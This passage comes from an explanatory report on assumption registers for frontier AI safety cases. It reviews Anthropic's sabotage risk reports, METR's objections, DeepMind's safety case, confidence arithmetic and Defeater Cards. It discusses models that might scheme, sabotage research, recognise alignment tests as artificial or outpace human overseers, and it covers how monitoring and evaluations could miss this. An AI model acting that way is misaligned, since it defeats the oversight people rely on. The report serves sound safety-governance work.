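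A register would have helped most with questions about the system and its setting, because DeepMind presumably knew the answers. A developer may be unable to list a threat that nobody has imagined, but it can find out which of its teams use a model and what tools they connect to it. A register with fixed questions on these points would have spared the reviewers some guesswork, whereas a blank page headed "assumptions" might not have prompted DeepMind to mention them. Measure 7.3 of the EU code covers much of this information, and Measure 7.2 covers the conditions under which the safety case would no longer be valid.

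A fixed question about the threshold for severe harm would instead have forced DeepMind to make a decision it had avoided, because it had thought about the threshold and chosen not to set one.

The reviewers thought that close contact with DeepMind would also have let them reject the safety case early and ask for the missing information before spending more time on it. Many of their eventual findings were already among the doubts they wrote down on first reading, at least when they pooled their notes. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety engineering found more.

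At the end, the reviewers went back to their own list of first doubts and found a few significant points they had never developed. One was that DeepMind treated the ability to scheme as something a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part. A list can therefore help reviewers keep track of an unstated premise once one of them has noticed it.

DeepMind's case is only one example, which the company chose to publish, and DeepMind was more explicit than most. At a company that publishes less, a mandatory register might reveal more than the reviewers' experience suggests, but the entries might also be less frank.

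### Anthropic's list of load-bearing claims

Since 2025, Anthropic has published reports that come closer to a register. They argue that its models pose little risk of sabotage, which it defines as autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) described the first report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy.

Anthropic's 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 includes a table of 13 "load-bearing" claims that future events could plausibly invalidate, each with at least one circumstance that would cast doubt on it. Some of these circumstances are very specific. One claim is that many forms of monitoring give visibility into a model's behaviour. It would come into doubt if Anthropic used a model in a relevant setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what the model was doing. The claim that progress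 is gradual would come into doubt if a new model went through at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

These entries are much more useful than boilerplate, and no law required Anthropic to write them. But the table has a narrower purpose than a full register. It helps readers decide whether the report's conclusions still apply to later models. It has no columns for the support behind each claim or the person responsible.

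A precise number can also rest on a weak measurement. Anthropic wrote that a score above 60 per cent on a sabotage test called SHADE-Arena would "clearly be reason for concern". It later told reviewers privately that its experiments with the test had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than Anthropic had reported. Someone who read only the table would not have known that the test results were in doubt.

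Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic addressed the first assumption on Barnett and Thiergart's list, that the developer has considered every relevant threat. It described eight routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. It claimed that these routes, and similar ones that the same safeguards address, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk, but it did not claim that the eight routes were a complete list. This more modest claim is still partly about threats that nobody has described.

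### What METR disputed

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports with much better access than DeepMind's reviewers had. It accepts no payment from AI companies for this work, though the companies give it access to their models. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

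For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR's later *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines a different argument, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

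METR's main disputes with Anthropic's assumptions in these two reviews were as follows.

| Anthropic's assumption | METR's objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning | They could also arise in other stages of training | METR dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report |
| Opus 4.6 is similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's behaviour to be reassuring | Private information suggested that the changes between them might be too large | Remained, as a minor issue |
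| The alignment tests would reveal dangerous goals | The model may recognise that a test is artificial, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour | Remained, as a significant issue |
| AI research is an early indicator for the automation of other dangerous research | Probably true, but Anthropic gave no explicit argument for it | Remained, as a significant issue |
| Risk is low as long as AI cannot fully automate research | AI that did everything except set the direction could still speed up progress enormously | Remained, as a significant issue |

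METR also found that Anthropic's table of 13 claims left one out. One of Anthropic's eight routes to catastrophe was sabotage inside another AI company. The argument that this was unlikely would be much weaker if another major developer used Claude on a large scale with poorer safeguards. The table had a row for governments that rely heavily on Claude, but none for rival developers. METR wanted the claim included "like in the Summer 2025 Sabotage Risk Report", which suggests that Anthropic had listed it before and then dropped it. METR's review of the revised report still included the objection.

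Reviewers could find this gap without secret information, by comparing the table with the eight routes or with the previous year's version. Private access mattered more for the assumption that Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.5. METR doubted that assumption because of what Anthropic had told it about changes in scale and training, and it had to reword its objection before publication to reveal less about those changes. The public can read the assumption and the objection, but not the facts needed to judge whether the objection is right.

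### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's tests of whether Opus 4.6 could automate research had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to the software around it.

At first, three of them answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic asked only these five to clarify what they meant. In its March 2026 review, METR wrote that all five then changed their answers, and warned that they might have felt pressured to. After seeing more details, METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, which gave it no reason to think the pressure had been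 strong.

The answer options were a bigger problem, because the lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same result as sixteen who thought it was zero, so the survey couldn't show that the risk was very low. Its wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers, as one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended a more neutral survey with more participants and an option for chances below 1 per cent.

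In an assumption register, "staff survey: 0 of 16" would have looked like specific evidence with a number and a source. METR found the survey's weakness because Anthropic gave it the questions and described the follow-up conversations.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic received a draft of METR's sabotage review on 25 February 2026 and returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic should state more clearly which capabilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally as testable claims. METR expected the public report to reflect these revisions. Outside review can therefore improve a developer's argument within a week, at least when the developer is willing.

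The research-automation review led to smaller changes. METR withdrew one significant objection and one minor one because it expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey and to add the word "modest" before "scaffolding" (the software around the model). Four significant objections remained, including those about the answer options, the indicator and partial automation, and METR still considered the evidence inadequate.

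In the sabotage review, some of Anthropic's answers persuaded METR but did not appear in the public report. METR dropped two objections because of private explanations and downgraded a third, about whether training tasks rewarded models for seeking power, after Anthropic described further checks. A later reviewer with only the public report might have to raise the same points again.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in both reviews, but partly for reasons that Anthropic had not given, including that the public had by then used Opus 4.6 for weeks or months without a major incident. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report on research automation. A safety case is supposed to justify a release beforehand, but the evidence from public use only became available after release.

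METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews. METR still published substantial criticism, but it wanted Anthropic's control over future reviews limited to removing sensitive details. Reviewers with less access can be freer to publish. DeepMind's reviewers, for example, needed only the published paper.

### The August 2026 report

METR's review of the research-automation argument did not cover the same Anthropic report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, disclosed a problem in that area. One of the company's classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for 11 months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists. The gap led Anthropic to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from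 known chemical and biological weapons. The assumption that a safeguard is working is easy to overlook, as with the test machines that were unexpectedly online. Listing that assumption in a register would have caught this failure only if somebody had checked the classifier.

In its 186-page August report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, though with less confidence than before. METR then spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. METR had said the earlier argument overlooked this kind of partial automation.

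METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. He acknowledged that the redactions also made METR's work harder to check.

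## What a register needs if reviewers are to contest a safety case with it

A register is likely to help only if someone is able and obliged to contest it. The Nimrod's Hazard 73 was listed as "Open", but the people responsible could finish the safety case without dealing with it. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found several weak premises, but DeepMind had no duty to answer them. Anthropic revised a report within a week of METR's objections, but it was free to ignore them.

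On this view, a written premise does give reviewers something to attack, as proponents say, though sceptics are right that most lists will go unread. Whether reviewers contest a register depends on conditions that a regulator can set. Reviewers need expertise, time, and access to the model and the test records. They must also be required to give a written judgement on every critical entry, and the developer must be required to respond before release. A regulator without such reviewers would probably gain more by hiring some than by collecting registers.

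### What each entry should contain

Each part of an entry takes work, so it should prevent a failure that has happened or is very likely.

| Part of the entry | Failure it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The claim that the assumption supports | Boeing kept its assumptions about pilots apart from the requirements that depended on them, which made them hard to see during development | Someone must update the links whenever the argument changes |
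| What would show the assumption to be false | Wording such as "testing was appropriate", which no result could contradict | The developer commits itself in advance to a result that would count against it |
| The evidence, with a reference that the reviewer can follow | DeepMind named "threat modelling and examples" as support for a premise, and reviewers found neither | Some evidence is secret, so reviewers need confidential access |
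| The effect on the top-level claim if the assumption fails | Military safety cases gave trivial and catastrophic hazards equal attention | Working out the effect may take longer than writing the rest of the entry |
| An owner with the power to delay a release | An audit at Bhopal noted dangerous practices, and nobody made sure that anyone corrected them | Managers lose some control over the timetable |
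| A date for re-checking, and events that bring it forward | Ariane 5 engineers relied on a margin of safety that had held on Ariane 4 | Most re-checks will find nothing |

Besides a date, the entry should require a re-check whenever the model, its tools or its safeguards change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that many applications depend on a model that another company can update without notice.

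### Rewriting "elicitation was adequate"

In the register for the cyberattack example, the entry "elicitation was adequate" would be boilerplate. A reviewer can't test it, because the developer hasn't specified who the attacker is or what result would count as inadequate. A testable version might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | A person without technical training, using the model through its public interface, cannot solve more than 15 of the 40 test tasks with it after spending £10,000 and one month on better prompts and tools |
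| Claim it supports | The model does not raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Apprentices solve 20 of the tasks on average, and non-experts without the model solve 4 |
| Evidence | The testers' best result was 11 tasks after 400 hours of work on prompts and tools, and the last 100 hours added none. Further training on similar problems, which such an attacker could not do, raised the result to 13. The reviewer has the full logs |
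| What would show it false | Anyone within these limits solves 16 tasks or more |
| Effect of failure | At 16 to 19 tasks, the testers must repeat their work before release. At 20, the top-level claim loses its support |
| Owner | Head of evaluations, who can postpone the release |
| Re-check | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, its tools or its safeguards change, or if someone publishes a technique that adds three tasks or more |
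| Not covered | Attackers who steal the model's weights, who have a separate entry |

The reviewer can now give a small outside team £10,000 and a month. The assumption is false if the team solves 16 tasks and gains some support if it solves 12, although a better team might succeed. The reviewer can also read the logs to see whether the last 100 hours were a serious attempt, or argue that real attackers would spend more than £10,000.

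That last objection matters because a developer can write a precise entry with numbers that favour its safety case. For example, an attacker defined as having a budget of £50 would almost certainly fail. Reviewers should therefore contest the definition of the attacker before they look at the results. They also need a separate entry for the assumption that the test tasks predict real attacks, because more elicitation can't make up for tasks that don't.

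The outside team costs at least £10,000 plus a month's wages, and may delay the release. The developer could give the techniques and logs to the reviewer in confidence and publish the rest, to keep the techniques from rivals and attackers. Reviewers should request particular facts of this kind, since general requests to be more specific had limited success with company reports.

### How small doubts add up

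No reviewer can examine 200 entries this closely, but leaving entries out is risky because many small doubts can add up to a large one. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated how sure a developer would have to be of each part of a short argument to be 95 per cent sure of its conclusion.

The argument comes from the template by Goemans and colleagues and covers new kinds of cyberattack that nobody can test for in advance. The claim is that if criminals use the model for such an attack, the developer will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring has to detect the attack within one day, staff have to revise the safety case within five days, and the developer has to shut the model down within one more day. The argument has seven premises: these three claims, one about the evidence for each, and one about the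 step that combines the three claims.

Suppose the developer has the same confidence, *p*, in each of the seven components. There are two simple ways to find the value of *p* that gives 95 per cent overall:

- Multiplying the confidences: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927.
- Adding the doubts: 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929.

Either way, the developer needs about 99.3 per cent confidence in every component. Both methods assume that the conclusion holds if all seven components hold, and neither raises the overall confidence when components back each other up. Multiplying also assumes that the components are independent, or that each confidence figure already assumes the earlier components hold.

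Adding the doubts needs no assumption about independence, because the chance that at least one thing goes wrong is never more than the sum of the separate chances. The method therefore gives a minimum for confidence, and the true confidence is higher if the same event would cause several components to fail. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly wrote that this method, too, assumes independence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) lists it as the most cautious of its formulas, with no assumptions about dependence.

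Overall confidence falls sharply when confidence in the components is lower. In an illustration, the three smaller claims had confidences of 48, 81 and 56 per cent once the premises about evidence were included. Multiplying these gives an overall confidence of about 22 per cent. The doubts are 52, 19 and 44 per cent, which add up to more than 100, so the minimum overall confidence is zero.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby had proposed both methods as part of Assurance 2.0, their approach to building and judging safety cases. They no longer recommend either for general use, because the result falls as an argument gets longer, almost regardless of its content. If two independent checks support the same claim, for example, the doubts should be multiplied instead, so doubts of 5 and 10 per cent leave only 0.5 per cent. But when they reconsidered the seven-day argument, they found that multiplying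 the confidence in each step is correct there, since each step depends on the success of the one before. The figure of 99.3 per cent is therefore reasonable for a chain of necessary steps, but the same calculation does not suit every safety case.

A regulator should not use this arithmetic as a pass mark for registers. If a case needs 50 assumptions and confidence in each is 99.3 per cent, overall confidence is about 70 per cent when the confidences are multiplied, and at least 65 per cent when the doubts are added. A developer could raise the total to 95 per cent by deleting 43 assumptions from the register. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that removing part of an argument can likewise raise its calculated confidence. The deletion should also leave a visible gap in the logic, but a reviewer who looks only at the total won't see it.

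Counting resolved doubts gives developers an incentive to add trivial ones. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that gives the number of resolved doubts, or "defeaters", alongside the total, such as 9 out of 10. A developer could turn that into 99 out of 100 by raising 90 trivial doubts and resolving them all.

### Choosing the critical entries

The numbers are more useful for deciding where to look first. In the seven-day argument, raising confidence in the evidence on detection from 60 to 85 per cent would lift the overall figure from 22 to 31 per cent. Complete confidence in the evidence on revising the safety case would lift it only to 24 per cent, so reviewers with time for only one should examine detection. Barrett and colleagues suggest also considering how likely a doubt is to prove correct, how much work it would take to find out,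 and how much of the system or argument would have to change if it did.

These confidences are personal judgements, so a developer could keep an awkward assumption off the critical list by claiming to be sure of it. Honest confidence can also be wrong, as when the Ariane 5 engineers were sure that horizontal bias was safe. Whether an entry goes on the list should therefore depend on how much of the top-level claim would survive if the assumption were false. Confidence should affect only the order in which reviewers work through the list.

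The critical list might be limited to 20 entries, with the rest in an annex. This keeps the important entries from getting lost among trivial ones, but it may also hide a large total doubt in the annex. If the annex has 180 entries, each with a doubt of 0.1 per cent, together they could add up to 18 per cent, more than three times the total doubt allowed in the seven-day argument.

Assurance 2.0 has a rule for this problem. The standard that Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) set in *Assurance 2.0* allows some doubts to remain, provided that the developer knows about them, has examined them and has made a conscious decision about each. Their 2024 paper sorts the remaining doubts by risk, meaning the chance that the developer is wrong to accept a doubt combined with the worst that could follow:

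- **Significant:** the doubt is too risky to accept alone, so the developer must remove or reduce it.
- **Minor:** one such doubt is acceptable, but many together might not be. As they put it, "10 might be OK, but not 100".
- **Manageable:** a group of minor doubts whose number and combined risk are low enough to accept.
- **Negligible:** even many doubts of this kind don't matter.

Any doubts that remain at the end must be negligible individually and manageable in groups. The developer therefore has to justify the register as a whole as well as each entry in it.

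The rule is hard to apply when nobody can estimate the risk. Barrett and colleagues found no method for estimating it in Assurance 2.0, and one may be hard to find. In the seven-day argument, if the monitoring might be too slow, the developer has to estimate the harm from a late response to an attack it can't describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover whatever the cause. In a register, a doubt whose risk can't be estimated belongs on the critical list, marked as unmeasured.

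The limit on length should bind only the developer, so that a reviewer can move any annex entry onto the critical list. The developer should give a one-line reason why each annex entry is not critical. If 35 assumptions could each overturn the top-level claim, the developer should list all 35, which will show the reviewer that the safety case is fragile. Random checks of the annex would help less than these measures, because if one of the 180 entries is critical, a sample of ten has a one in 18 chance of including it.

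### Making the developer answer

Reviewers should write their own list of assumptions before they see the developer's, so that they don't simply accept its framing. This takes each of them several days, and much of the work will duplicate what the developer has done, but the differences between the lists are useful. If the reviewers list an assumption that the developer left out, the developer should add it or explain why the argument holds without it.

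Prompts can help reviewers with their lists. The checklist by Barrett and colleagues notes that the developer may have chosen an unusually hard test task, which would make a model look safer than it is. They also cite an external review that found a missile defence system vulnerable to accidental launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers not being strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe. This is one anecdote, but it agrees with the other evidence that outsiders notice different things.

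A register should keep every challenge and reply, including challenges that failed. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this because later assessors often have the same doubts and can look up the answers. Anthropic's private explanations to METR, for example, would then be available to the next reviewer. Someone has to maintain this record as it grows. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of checked safety cases that oversight bodies could use to compare systems and trace changes.

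Recording a challenge achieves little if the developer can ignore it. Under Assurance 2.0, an unanswered defeater leaves the claim it targets unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. The developer has to show that the doubt is mistaken, change the argument or the system, or openly accept the doubt and justify doing so. An unsupported claim may still be true. If a reviewer proves that elicitation was weak, for example, the model may be harmless, but the developer has lost its reason for saying so.

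A careless or hostile reviewer could use this rule to hold up a release with weak objections, so a challenge should count only if the reviewer explains which claim it affects and why. Even then, answering challenges will take time from people who could be running tests.

The regulator should also punish developers much more severely for hiding a weakness than for admitting one, or they will often be better off staying silent. For instance, admitting a weakness in the register might lead to more testing, while deliberately concealing it would lead to the same testing plus a fine and a delayed release. Reviewers' separate lists would help because they make hidden weaknesses more likely to be found.

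Punishing every omission would encourage padding and would be unfair to developers who honestly overlooked something. The penalty should apply only if the developer's own records show that staff knew about the assumption and had reason to think it critical. To prove this, the regulator needs access to those records, and employees who report omissions need protection. Staff may stop writing down their doubts as a result, which would make the safety case worse.

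### A fuller record for each doubt

A single register row is too small to record a serious dispute. Gohar and colleagues designed the Defeater Card, a roughly one-page form that records one defeater in detail. They drew on 46 papers and their own experience to produce 16 criteria for such a record, grouped into five themes.

| Theme | What the record should include |
|---|---|
| Origin | (1) How someone found the doubt; (2) the event that prompted it; (3) the version of the system and the stage of its life |
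| People | (4) The expertise of the people or software involved; (5) a trail of who contributed or challenged what |
| Reasons and scope | (6) Why someone raised, ranked or dismissed the doubt; (7) the premises behind it; (8) its severity, likelihood and implications for safety; (9) the conditions in which it applies; (10) the part of the system affected |
| Response | (11) What the developer will do, and the limits of that response; (12) how it will monitor the doubt and when it will look again; (13) the risk that remains; (14) how reliable the response is |
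| Debate | (15) Challenges, replies and alternative scenarios; (16) the status of the doubt and the decisions made at each review |

The card groups these under the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. Gohar and colleagues noticed that several defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". The questions prompt authors to explain how it might not work.

They tried the design on two cases. One was a drone that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. Its safety case assumed that combining sensors makes detection more reliable, but according to the card, badly calibrated sensors can reinforce one another's errors. The other was a circuit made of DNA, a technology that could one day deliver drugs to particular cells. Its designers had taken their timing limits from idealised conditions, but this was missing from the original safety argument.

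The drone card also shows why specific entries are useful. One field lists delayed evasive manoeuvres on two of eight test flights, and another lists the same problem in 15 per cent of 100 test missions. A reviewer could reasonably ask how the two figures are related, which is not explained on the card. An entry such as "occasional delays in testing" would not have prompted that question.

These cases show that people can fill in the cards and that doing so can bring out unstated assumptions. But the card's designers filled them in themselves and left trials with users to future research. Nobody yet knows whether a card would help ordinary reviewers find more faults. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors omit or misclassify doubts to make a safety case look strong.

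The time cards take is easy to underestimate. If one card takes three hours, 20 take 60 hours and 200 take 600. Developers should probably use cards only when someone challenges a critical entry.

### A table of doubts for a coding agent

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) listed doubts about a whole safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Over 12 weeks, a team of four acted as safety experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, and the team tried to build on DeepMind's published safety case for that model.

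They listed 18 defeaters, with the claim each one targets, its status and its severity. One had become irrelevant after the team replaced the claim it targeted, and the other 17 were unresolved. They rated six as high severity, including the possibility that the AI could act faster than anyone overseeing it could respond. They also warned readers not to treat an open defeater as evidence that the safety case will fail, since it marks a place that needs more evidence or argument. Regulators would have to read registers the same way, or developers would learn to mark every defeater as closed.

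Because of the doubts the team found, RobotCorp would decide whether to invest in better controls and more evidence instead of whether to deploy the agent. This is encouraging, but the company was imaginary and nobody stood to lose money from the delay. The table shows reviewers which doubts are unresolved, but it has no columns for an owner, a deadline or the evidence that would settle each one.

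A register entry should also identify any assumption that someone outside the developer has to keep true. DeepMind had relied on oversight inside Google, which RobotCorp, as a customer, would not get with the model. RobotCorp also wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million, while the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to give customers assumptions of use, as suppliers of car parts do.

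Executives who approve a release may understand the list less well than the reviewers do. The paper proposes that decision-makers record what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. For example, an executive may not know how a test works but may need only its result. If the decision depends on the gap, the executive should close it, explain whose judgement they are trusting and why, or put off the decision. The team wrote sample records but did not try the proposed tests of understanding on real decision-makers.

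### Measuring whether a register works

An experiment could measure whether a register helps reviewers find missing assumptions. Researchers would take a safety case with 12 load-bearing assumptions that experts had already identified, and delete every explicit mention of six of them. The argument would still depend on all 12. They would then assign reviewers at random to three groups and give everyone the same amount of time:

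- One group gets only the safety case.
- Another also gets a register of the six assumptions that remain in the text.
- A third gets the same register, but only after writing its own list.

Judges who don't know which group a reviewer was in would count how many of the six deleted assumptions each reviewer recovered. A vague remark such as "testing may be incomplete" would not count. If the group that gets the register at once recovers fewer than the group without one, the register has made reviewers complacent. If the group that writes its own list first does best, the extra days are justified.

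To test whether reviewers challenge what they read, the researchers could also make two of the listed assumptions false and include the evidence against them in the test records. Another group could receive the same register with 100 trivial entries added, to measure how much padding harms the review.

The study would have to be fairly large. If reviewers without a register recover two of the six on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4, researchers would need about 31 reviewers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of one at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With three groups and two days per reviewer, the study would take 186 person-days, about twice the effort of the DeepMind review. Few people have experience of frontier AI safety cases, so a first study might use engineers and a more familiar system, such as the insulin pump.

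Such an experiment can't measure how well reviewers find premises that nobody has thought of, because the researchers have to know the premises in advance. It also leaves out the commercial and legal pressure on authors. A regulator could study that pressure after introducing a register by recording how many challenges led to new tests, a narrower claim or a delayed release. After each serious incident, it could check whether the failed assumption was on the critical list, in the annex or missing altogether. The developer is ranking assumptions badly if the failed ones are repeatedly in the annex, and the review is at fault if they were on the critical list and nobody had challenged them.
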